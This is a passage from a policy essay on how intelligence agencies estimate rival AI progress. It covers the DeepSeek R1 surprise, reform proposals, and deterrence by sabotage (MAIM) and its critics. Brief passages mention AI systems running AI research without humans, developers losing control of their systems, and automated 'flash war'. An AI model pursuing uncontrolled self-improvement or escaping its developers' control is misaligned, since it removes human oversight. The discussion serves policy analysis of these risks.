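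The four-month figure comes from several related measurements. Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). UK AISI put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), based on the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about seven months since 2019. The choice of rate makes a large difference, because doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3 times in a year, and doubling every 89 days means about 17 times.

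There are other reasons for doubt. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR also considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its current tests contain too few tasks that long. The strongest models have reached that range. The tasks are mostly software problems with a clear measure of success, so the trend may not apply to research or military planning. The trend also follows the best models in the world, which have mostly been American, so the Chinese rate could differ.

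A January 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists shows how quickly estimates can go out of date. It includes a paper written for a meeting the previous September, which says that the best systems can complete software tasks that take people just over two hours, and that this length is doubling every seven months. Also in January, METR put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Some of the increase came from a revised set of tests, on which GPT-5, already available in September, scored 214 minutes. Even so, after only four months, a reader who took the paper's figure as current would have been wrong by a factor of more than two.

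An agency can reduce the problem by dating the evidence as well as the document and by stating the growth rate it assumes. It could also set an expiry date for each part of the estimate. A description of what the rival's best model can do might expire after three months, or sooner if the rival releases a new model, while a judgement about Beijing's aims might last a year. The analyst would then review only the parts that had expired.

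## Passing on the warning, and the DeepSeek surprise

An estimate is of no use until it reaches someone who can act on it. In the United States, an analyst's draft goes to her supervisors and to colleagues in other agencies before a briefer takes it to an official. Suppose a finding about a rival has an 80 percent chance of getting through each of four steps: the analyst sees why it matters, her managers publish it, the right official reads it, and the official believes it. The chance that it gets through all four is

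0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent.

A reform that perfected any one step would raise this only to 51 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how a government can improve its intelligence collection and still be surprised.

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 is the best-known surprise of this kind in AI. Much of the relevant information was public beforehand, so outsiders can work out what an analyst could have known and when, even though the agencies' reports are still secret.

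### What was public before R1

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade shares. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. The A100 was then the most advanced AI chip, and the United States did not restrict its sale to China until late August that year. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, all large technology companies, so a search for Chinese companies with at least 10,000 A100s would have produced a list of five. The alarm in the constructed example might still have missed High-Flyer, because it counts the chips at each site separately.

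High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023. Liang Wenfeng, who runs both, told Chinese interviewers that year how the fund's stock of chips had grown and said the fund had ample money for research towards AGI. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article published soon after R1, lists further signs from 2023 Chinese press profiles, including a large office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. It adds that Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) in computing vouchers. These signs are much weaker than the chips, since many start-ups rent offices and talk about AGI, and other developers in Hangzhou could claim vouchers. Chinese developers had announced more than a hundred language models by the end of 2023, and DeepSeek's first models attracted little attention abroad.

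The evidence became stronger in 2024. In May DeepSeek released V2, whose low price set off a price war among Chinese AI companies, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis began writing about the company. In August DeepSeek's engineers published a paper describing a cluster of 10,000 A100s. On 20 November the company put a preview of R1 online and reported that it scored about as well on some mathematics tests as o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had come out only ten weeks earlier. The following week ChinaTalk published an English translation of a long interview with Liang, and on 26 December DeepSeek released V3, the model underlying R1.

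By the end of November, an analyst who read Chinese and understood the technology could have written that a company with at least 10,000 advanced chips had come close to matching OpenAI's newest kind of model and would probably release a full version within months. She could not have known the release date and would have had little basis for predicting how share prices would move.

The Cipher Brief cites reports that Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. But the newsletter From the New World says its writer never heard anyone in Washington mention the company that year, and thinks that ideas that researchers and industry take for granted need about two years to reach the capital. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't cover classified briefings.

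### The reaction in Washington

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. The United States then had no Senate-confirmed DNI for more than three weeks. On 27 January DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. Trump described the release as a wake-up call.

That week Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" He told reporters that someone had suggested to him that China might be lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). His committee receives classified briefings, so his question suggests that he had not received a settled assessment, though he may have been unable to discuss one in public. In August Mint's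 *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025) quoted him as saying that the intelligence agencies were "caught off guard".

Other politicians quickly proposed policies. Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* reports that John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, called for stronger export controls, while Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to end cooperation with China on AI. Members of both parties saw DeepSeek as a threat but could not agree on a response, according to NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers*. At a House hearing in April, Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, another think tank, said he was "as stunned as all of you" by how fast China had caught up. Fist pointed out in testimony the same month that DeepSeek's impact had surprised Washington even though its research was public and its reliance on American chips was known.

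### How surprising was R1?

Many specialists thought the reaction excessive. CSIS argues that DeepSeek's performance and costs continued long-standing trends, and that the only real surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had achieved them. It cites an estimate by Epoch AI that better methods are worth a threefold increase in compute each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability should fall to about a seventh in 21 months, the time between the releases of GPT-4 and V3. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

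6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend, but the comparison doesn't suggest a break from it.

Much of the alarm came from the claimed training cost. In its paper on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Many commentators took this for the cost of R1, or for everything DeepSeek had spent. The figure covers only V3's official training, and DeepSeek said in the paper that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If those chips were all equally fast, they could supply 2.788 million chip-hours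 in about 56 hours. The two dollar figures could both be right, because the first is the cost of renting chips for V3's official training and the second is the total spent on servers.

It is harder to tell which chips DeepSeek used. The company said it had trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. It had a motive to hide any H100s, which it could not legally buy. CSIS thinks DeepSeek did use H800s, since many of its engineering tricks are most useful on chips with slow links, but says this doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company.

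In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025), president of the Council on Foreign Relations, collected the views of its specialists. One of them, Rush Doshi, divided commentators into "downplayers", who thought DeepSeek had relied on chips it could not acknowledge, and "hypers", who thought it had shown how to cope with fewer. The downplayers concluded that export controls worked, and the hypers that they were a mistake. A count of DeepSeek's chips from the intelligence agencies could have helped to settle the argument, and would have been more useful to officials that week than further commentary.

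### Did the agencies know?

The agencies may have failed to grasp how capable DeepSeek was, understood it but issued no warning, or issued a warning that officials ignored. Senior officials would have been surprised in all three cases, so their surprise doesn't show which one occurred.

Warner's remark is the best public evidence that the agencies did not know. He had access to classified material, and he was talking about the agencies, not the officials who read their reports. But three words in a news story are too few to establish whether the agencies had missed the company, underrated its model or failed to foresee the effect on markets. Warner used the phrase again in December 2025, when he said that the United States "got caught off guard" by an advanced chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, according to Newsio (2025). He also said, according to the same report, that the country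 had seriously expanded its spying on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology only in the past two to three years. If so, the effort was still new when DeepSeek was founded.

The Cipher Brief's article leans towards the view that people knew and did not warn. It argues that the agencies had probably not gone beyond initial research, because some national security staff had used the chatbot, yet policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A Pentagon employee who tries a chatbot is not necessarily an intelligence analyst and may not report it to anyone. Officials can also profess surprise to avoid explaining why they did nothing.

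There is a little evidence that officials had reason to expect a close competitor. According to the Washington Times (2025), OpenAI told officials from the National Security Council and the Energy Department that it was four to six months ahead, and DeepSeek followed five months later. The timing should not have astonished anyone who remembered the briefing. Still, the estimate came from OpenAI rather than an intelligence agency, and it was much less specific than a warning that a particular Chinese company was about to catch up.

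Most likely, some analysts knew the company and its papers, but nobody senior had concluded that its next model would matter to the president. This is a guess from incomplete public evidence. Dated documents would settle it, such as items in the President's Daily Brief from November 2024 to January 2025 or the questions its readers sent back. A December report that named DeepSeek and described the R1 preview would show that the agencies had known. If the Daily Brief contained nothing, a less senior official might still have received a warning in another form. The congressional intelligence committees could ask for these records without publishing them.

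### When officials are the weak point

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that decision-makers most often made the crucial mistake in the best-known intelligence failures. Analysts sometimes made it, and the people who collected the intelligence seldom did. Decision-makers are overloaded and have policies to defend. In the spring of 1941, for example, Stalin received dozens of reports that Germany was preparing to invade, and dismissed many of them as attempts to provoke a war. Betts concluded that some failures are inevitable and that reforms bring problems of their own. If agencies warn more readily to avoid missing threats, officials receive more false alarms and start to ignore warnings.

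The American chip controls are a better-documented case of slow reaction than R1. According to CSIS, the officials who wrote the October 2022 rules assumed Nvidia would need years to develop a new chip for China. But Nvidia could slow the links on its existing A100s and sell them as A800s, and it soon had the H800 as well. Former officials told CSIS the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. The government blocked both chips ten months later, in October 2023, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Some of the delay may have been spent drafting rules and consulting allies. More intelligence would have done little to shorten it, because the people responsible already knew about the problem.

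Betts's argument fits R1 less well. In his classic cases officials had received warnings, but no public record shows that anyone gave Joe Biden or Trump a clear one about DeepSeek. Agencies can also use the argument to excuse vague warnings, which officials can hardly be blamed for ignoring. A report that Chinese developers were making steady progress would have been true in any month and would have given officials nothing to act on. A useful warning in November 2024 would have named DeepSeek, put a probability on a full release within three months, and identified the policies based on the assumption that China was two years behind.

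### Did it happen again?

In June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, based on conversations with officials, that China and Japan had come closer to the American AI frontier "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". That week the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had jointly warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away.

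Other evidence supports part of this. UK AISI, for example, found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in hacking since 2025. But Axios used a ranking that put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.5, while CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 similar to the older GPT-5.2. The Japanese example, Fugu Ultra, passes work to other developers' models, so it is poor evidence that Japan can train a frontier model itself.

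It is harder to check what the agencies had anticipated, and the Axios report about it is believable but unconfirmed. The threat assessment that ODNI published in March contains no forecast of the gap, so outsiders have nothing to compare with the result. The claim comes from unnamed officials, in a week when their agencies wanted companies to take AI threats more seriously. Tests of Chinese models can't corroborate it either, since they measure the models and not the agencies' expectations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. That criticism is related, but it is about theft.

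Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios published *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) the same day. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026) that K3 had surprised the American technology industry. Two days after the launch, Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, according to *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026). Analysts cited in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

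Politicians again raised the possibility of restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*, and DW reported that Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Thorbecke calls the response a panic, and another version of her column, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), argues that a ban would handicap American researchers while developers everywhere else kept using the models. American AI companies may also gain from the alarm. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* cites a Bloomberg columnist who called China's advances a potential "gift" to these companies because the advances strengthen the case against regulation.

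K3 should not have shocked specialists. Another Moonshot model, K2 Thinking, had prompted the same comparison with DeepSeek eight months earlier, as The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025) reported. The lead among Chinese developers had changed hands repeatedly in 2026, according to another article in Fortune (2026), which mentions DeepSeek's V4 in April and GLM-5.2 in June. Someone who followed these releases could have expected another strong Chinese model that summer, though perhaps without knowing which company would release it. The reports about K3 describe surprise in industry and alarm in government, but neither reaction shows that the agencies had failed to expect it.

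Governments had become faster at publishing test results since R1. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models eight months after R1 appeared. In 2026, it and UK AISI published their tests of K3's hacking ability a week after the launch. At that speed, officials would have had a first result for R1 by 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell. That would have given Warner a partial answer while he was asking his question, though it would probably not have calmed investors, who were worried about demand for chips. Howard Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, reports that K3 revived that worry, although analysts expected demand for computing to keep rising.

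### Would a new intelligence centre have helped?

SCSP, a policy group that Eric Schmidt founded, proposed a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center in 2022, more than two years before R1. SCSP's *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* would make the centre policymakers' main source of economic, financial and technological intelligence. The Cipher Brief's article proposes creating it by promoting a small existing office, ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology. The centre would write assessments, plan collection and handle contact with companies. The article also proposes that the National Intelligence Council brief Congress and the public every year on the most important technologies.

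Such a centre would have made somebody responsible in 2024 for tracking a Chinese company with no well-known link to the army. It would have helped most if several people had each seen part of the evidence and nobody had put it together. It would have helped less if officials were not listening to warnings, and its staff could easily have started with Alibaba and Baidu and never reached the hedge fund behind DeepSeek.

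By late 2026 no such centre had been announced. Instead, Gabbard had said in August 2025 that she would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent. A smaller ODNI could still set up a centre by moving people from other work, but the teams that lost them would object.

### Talking to companies

The Cipher Brief's article says that analysts have to clear heavy bureaucratic hurdles before they can approach American companies, because the agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection. It argues for loosening the rules. In 2024 an analyst could have learned a good deal from SemiAnalysis, or from engineers who had tried DeepSeek's V2. But the article also says that R1 surprised many of the leading American AI developers, so an analyst who consulted them might have been reassured.

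The restrictions exist to keep agencies that spy on foreigners from collecting information on Americans. Companies also have their own interests. A developer that wants tighter chip controls or lighter regulation has a reason to describe China as close behind, while one seeking investors may prefer to claim a comfortable lead. An analyst could reduce this bias by asking several competitors the same question and recording what each stands to gain.

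Contact has grown a great deal since R1, though mostly through sales. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Mint reports that every American intelligence agency now widely uses language models. A supplier may be even less inclined to tell its customer that a cheaper foreign model is nearly as good.

Intelligence agencies' access to unreleased American models is still disputed. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May 2026 that it would be "insane" for the agencies not to get early access to models useful for hacking, and that the Commerce Department should have a role too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Executive Order 14409 has since set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August, Sen.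 Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the standards were opaque, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Early access gives analysts a better basis for judging foreign models, but it would have added little with R1 because OpenAI's o1 was already on sale.

### Reading what is already public

More open-source intelligence work fits this case best, since nearly all the useful evidence was in papers, interviews and published models. It is also an old idea. *Congress to the intel community* (Merchant, 2023) describes a review by House Democrats of the first weeks of the COVID pandemic, which found that the most useful early warnings had come from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts. Merchant reports that the agencies neglect such material because officers on classified networks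 often can't easily reach the ordinary internet and because, in Himes's view, people join the CIA for the excitement of stealing secrets.

SCSP adds that general analysts can't do this work in their spare time, because foreign websites increasingly demand a local phone number or official identification, and getting around these barriers takes training. It also says current security rules keep out many qualified candidates who have lived in China. That would exclude some of the people best able to read a profile of DeepSeek and recognise its importance.

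People disagree about whether open-source intelligence needs its own agency. Opponents told Merchant that one would add bureaucracy and take resources from existing agencies. Commercial data also often includes information about Americans, which raises privacy concerns. Carmen Medina, a former deputy director of intelligence at the CIA, suggested a cheaper test: having a group of open-source analysts compete for several years with colleagues who have top-secret clearances. The result would be useful whichever group won, if both had to submit dated forecasts.

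In March 2024 ODNI and the CIA published a strategy that called open-source intelligence the "INT of first resort" (an INT is a type of intelligence). DeepSeek released R1 ten months later, so the strategy either had too little time to work or changed too little about what analysts read.

### More money for CAISI, and more spying

The most ambitious proposals come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which Fist represented at the 2025 hearing. Its 2026 report is about the risks of AI systems that automate AI research and was not prompted by DeepSeek. It recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and cites an earlier proposal for a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute has suggested between $50 million and $100 million. These sums are tiny beside the roughly $90 billion that the United States was spending on intelligence when Merchant wrote.

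IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. In 2024 such an office could have tested V2 in May and V3 at the end of December, then told the White House what it found without waiting for several agencies to agree on a text. The preview of R1 would have been harder to test, because it ran only on DeepSeek's service. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, existed by then but focused on American models.

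IFP also wants the CIA, the NSA and the FBI to direct more collection at Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and their computer systems. Specialists from the agencies would work together in one organisation, and analysts of Chinese technology would see all the raw intercepts and source reports on their subject. Private AI specialists would help to interpret them. Of all the proposals, only this one could have revealed R1's release date or the true number of DeepSeek's chips before the company disclosed them. However, the agencies would first have had to make DeepSeek a target, and the company was only about 18 months old when it released R1, which left little time to recruit a source. Wider access to raw reports would also increase the damage that one leaker could do.

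CAISI has greatly increased its testing of Chinese models since 2025, but the $84 million and the joint organisation were still recommendations when IFP published its report. The agencies may have reorganised their work on China in secret.

Amy Zegart, in *I Spy a Problem*, gives a reason to doubt that money is the main obstacle. American agencies failed to adapt to terrorism in the 1990s, when their budgets were shrinking, and are struggling to adapt to new technology now, when their budgets are larger than ever. She blames the way they are organised. CAISI can hardly test more models without more staff and computing, but Zegart's argument suggests that the direct line to a senior official matters at least as much as the budget.

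For DeepSeek, the cheapest effective fix would probably have been a few analysts who read Chinese technical papers and could send a short warning directly to the White House. They would not have needed secret sources. It is unclear whether anyone would have acted on the warning in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

### Warning about a network

DeepSeek had a name, a founder and a release date, but an official warned about the forty teams in the constructed example would be given none of these. She would reasonably ask what she was supposed to do about teams that had done nothing alarming on their own.

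The analyst could warn about an ability instead. In the earlier calculation, combining three versions of the teams' model raised the success rate of an attack from 22.5 to 73 percent. She can report that freely available models can now do this when combined, and name the kinds of software at risk. Because the models are public, she can probably keep the report unclassified and send it to the engineers who have to fix the software.

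Reading public sources and testing combinations of models would therefore still work against a network that publishes its work. Spying on executives would not help, because nobody is in charge. Cloud companies could identify who rents their chips, but each sees only its own customers.

Gradual progress makes such a warning easy to postpone. If the combined success rate rises by five percentage points every two months, no single report will look like news. The analyst and the official could agree beforehand on a rate, such as 50 percent, at which the analyst will send the official a report immediately, whatever else is happening.

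## Deciding when the estimate is uncertain

Officials often have to respond to a warning about a rival's AI project before anyone can confirm it. Ignoring a real project leaves their country unprepared, while believing in an imaginary one could start an arms race or lead to an attack on a country that had no such project.

How sure she needs to be depends on what she is thinking of doing. Suppose that fixing flaws in power-station software early costs 1 unit and saves 50 if the rival's project is real. The repair is worthwhile if the probability of a real project is above 2 percent. Now suppose that sabotaging the rival's data centre brings a net gain of 50 if the project is real and a net loss of 100 if it isn't. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

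p × 50 > (1 − p) × 100,

which means a probability above 67 percent. In the earlier calculation, a year without an alarm left a 17 percent chance of a hidden network. On that estimate the official should repair the software and leave the data centre alone, and she can make both decisions without waiting for better intelligence. These costs are invented, though, and specialists disagree about the real ones.

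### Ambiguity, speed and belief

Much of the disagreement appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have come. A state that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive will assume the worst and build up its own forces, which alarms the rival. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and argues that faster progress would shorten the dangerous period if rivals could observe it. AGI might then help governments forecast how an adversary would react to a blockade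 or sanctions.

The last step is doubtful. James Fearon, another contributor, argues that even a superintelligent system could not reliably predict whether two countries will go to war, because too many small events influence the outcome. Racing to finish sooner may also make each year more dangerous. Suppose uncertainty brings a 3 percent risk of a serious crisis each year. The chance of at least one crisis is then 46 percent over 20 years and 26 percent over 10. But if racing to finish in 10 years instead of 20 doubles the yearly risk to 6 percent, the chance over those 10 years is also 46 percent.

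Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, thinks racing does raise the risk. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. The crises he fears include a preemptive attack and a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Brundage's timetable has proved too fast in at least one respect, though his evidence of corner-cutting doesn't depend on it. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 was then still failing about half of METR's five-hour software tasks.

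Kreps and Brundage both want governments to be able to observe one another's progress. Kreps assumes moderate transparency from the start, while Brundage thinks governments will have to negotiate it. Brundage's assumption is safer because competition gives developers a reason to hide their best work.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that the risk of war depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, which could still destroy some of the invader's cities. If that is right, coming second would be less harmful than many people fear. But a leader who believes that second place means ruin may still order an attack, much as Japan's leaders did in 1941 when they thought their position was desperate. Mueller adds that, rather than attack American AI projects, Beijing might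 prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, no great power would let a rival build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) and use it to dominate everyone else.

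A state would start with espionage and covert sabotage, for example by having an insider tamper with a model. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss these steps in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that attacks would kill fewer people. The clearest trigger they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation builds the next.

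The threat works as intended only if a state can see several things, most of which are harder to see in a network. The last column of the table uses the constructed example.

| What the state must see | One large laboratory | The forty linked teams |
|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | Satellite pictures show its data centre | Every site is below the alarm threshold |
| That it has crossed the line | Only an insider or stolen records would show this | Each team's records cover a small part of the work |
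| How much time is left | Its own staff may not know | Nobody has an overall schedule |
| Where to strike | Chips, power and cooling are in a few places | There are forty sites, and copies of the model elsewhere |
| Whether the attack worked | Power use drops or releases stop | Other teams continue from published versions |

Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres. That is fair for the largest sites, but public detection methods become much less reliable below about 10,000 chips. Even a perfect picture of a large site would not show whether people or AI systems were directing the research inside.

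Mistakes would be common even with good monitoring. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of crossing the line in a given year, and a monitoring system detects 90 percent of real crossings but gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. Only 49 percent of its alarms would be correct, below the 67 percent needed to make sabotage worthwhile in the example above.

Sabotage would also achieve less against the forty teams. An agency that had identified twelve of them could disable all twelve and still leave 22,400 of the 32,000 chips running. It might do more damage by attacking something all the teams use, such as the site where they share their models, but that would also harm thousands of users outside the network. Nobody in the network could order the other teams to stop, so the attacker would have to threaten their government, which may not control them either.

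Defenders of the proposal could reasonably answer that it was never meant for such a network, which has about 3 percent of the computing power of the largest known AI data centre. A superintelligence project would probably need far more. But part of automated research is running trained models, which scattered chips do well, so small sites may matter more as AI systems take over research.

### Critics and replies

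Several critics focus on what states can observe. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher also works, adds that sabotage might fail to stop a project, which would weaken the threat.

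Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. Spies already watch foreign AI projects, and military hackers prepare ways to disrupt them. Deterrence would give this activity some rules. It wouldn't need exact red lines, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion could succeed within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

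The reply about visibility is only partly convincing. States would be ignorant of each other's progress in any case, but a doctrine that recommends sabotage makes it easier to act on a wrong estimate. The power-grid comparison also has a weakness, because everyone notices when a grid fails, but a government might never learn that a foreign laboratory had automated its research.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a less encouraging precedent. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to begin the secret weapons programme that UN inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War. A state that expects sabotage similarly has a reason to split its AI work among many small sites, which would leave its rivals knowing less about it.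 Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and other transparency measures partly to prevent a hidden, heavily defended race, but a state would have to accept those measures before it decided to hide its work.

Better defences could also make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if AI-driven surveillance and security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. States could then threaten only missile strikes, so any attempt to stop a project would risk war from the start.

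### Preparing without knowing

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest a strategy that depends less on estimates of the rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

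Much of this, including backup power and repaired software, would help whether the danger came from one laboratory, forty teams or a criminal group. Officials also need less certainty to approve such measures, because they do little harm if the rival's project turns out not to exist. However, Mueller notes in his 2025 paper that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can choose whatever weak point remains. The part of the strategy that counters enemy weapons still requires intelligence about what those weapons can do.

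Rideout conflicts with deterrence by sabotage over how well AI projects should be protected. Frelinger and Mueller want the projects to survive an attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see too much protection as a serious escalation. A state can't protect a data centre from sabotage and also leave it vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. Rideout is the better choice when the estimate is weak, because a mistake does less harm. But it does little about the risk that a developer might lose control of its own system, which Hendrycks and Khoja also emphasise.

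### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has also observed how people might respond to a doubtful report about a foreign project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in which players had to recommend a course of action to the US president. In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

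The players had to judge whether both technical claims were believable. For the Chinese programme, that meant asking what limits an AI developer's progress and whether $200 billion could overcome those limits in a year. They wanted the government to have its own way to track frontier AI at home and abroad, and to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data.

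The players' recommendations depended heavily on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who were more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. These differences fit Mueller's argument well, because everyone had received the same reports.

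Six runs of one scenario can't show how a real president would decide, or how likely such a Chinese programme is. The players knew that a bad choice wouldn't lead to war. The exercise also can't prove that the expertise they asked for would have improved their decisions, because RAND didn't compare groups with and without it. And the scenario supplied the facts that are hardest to obtain: a decision by the Chinese leadership, a budget and a deadline. A version based on the forty teams would have to start with scattered evidence and no decision by anyone.

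Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that governments should prepare for crises that may force a decision, because nobody can know exactly how AI will develop. A government could, for example, decide now who would check a claim like the Chinese one and how many days they would have.

### What agreed disclosure could add

Governments could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing to show each other more. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. In one design, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which is fast enough for answering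 users but too slow for sharing a training run. Such limits could keep the forty teams from training a large model together, though each could still run small experiments.

Chip records would help inspectors find gaps. Brundage suggests that a country account for how it uses its computing power, so that only a small amount remains unexplained. But a small percentage can still be a lot of chips. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China are equivalent to 1.8 million H100s. If inspectors could account for 98 percent of that, the remainder would be equivalent to 36,000 H100s, more than the entire network's hardware in the constructed example.

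Whistleblowers may notice things that inspectors can't. Scher proposes offering them secure channels, rewards, and asylum that extends to their families. One model for the rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a country has no right to refuse. No government has ever requested one, so this legal power may be politically difficult to use.

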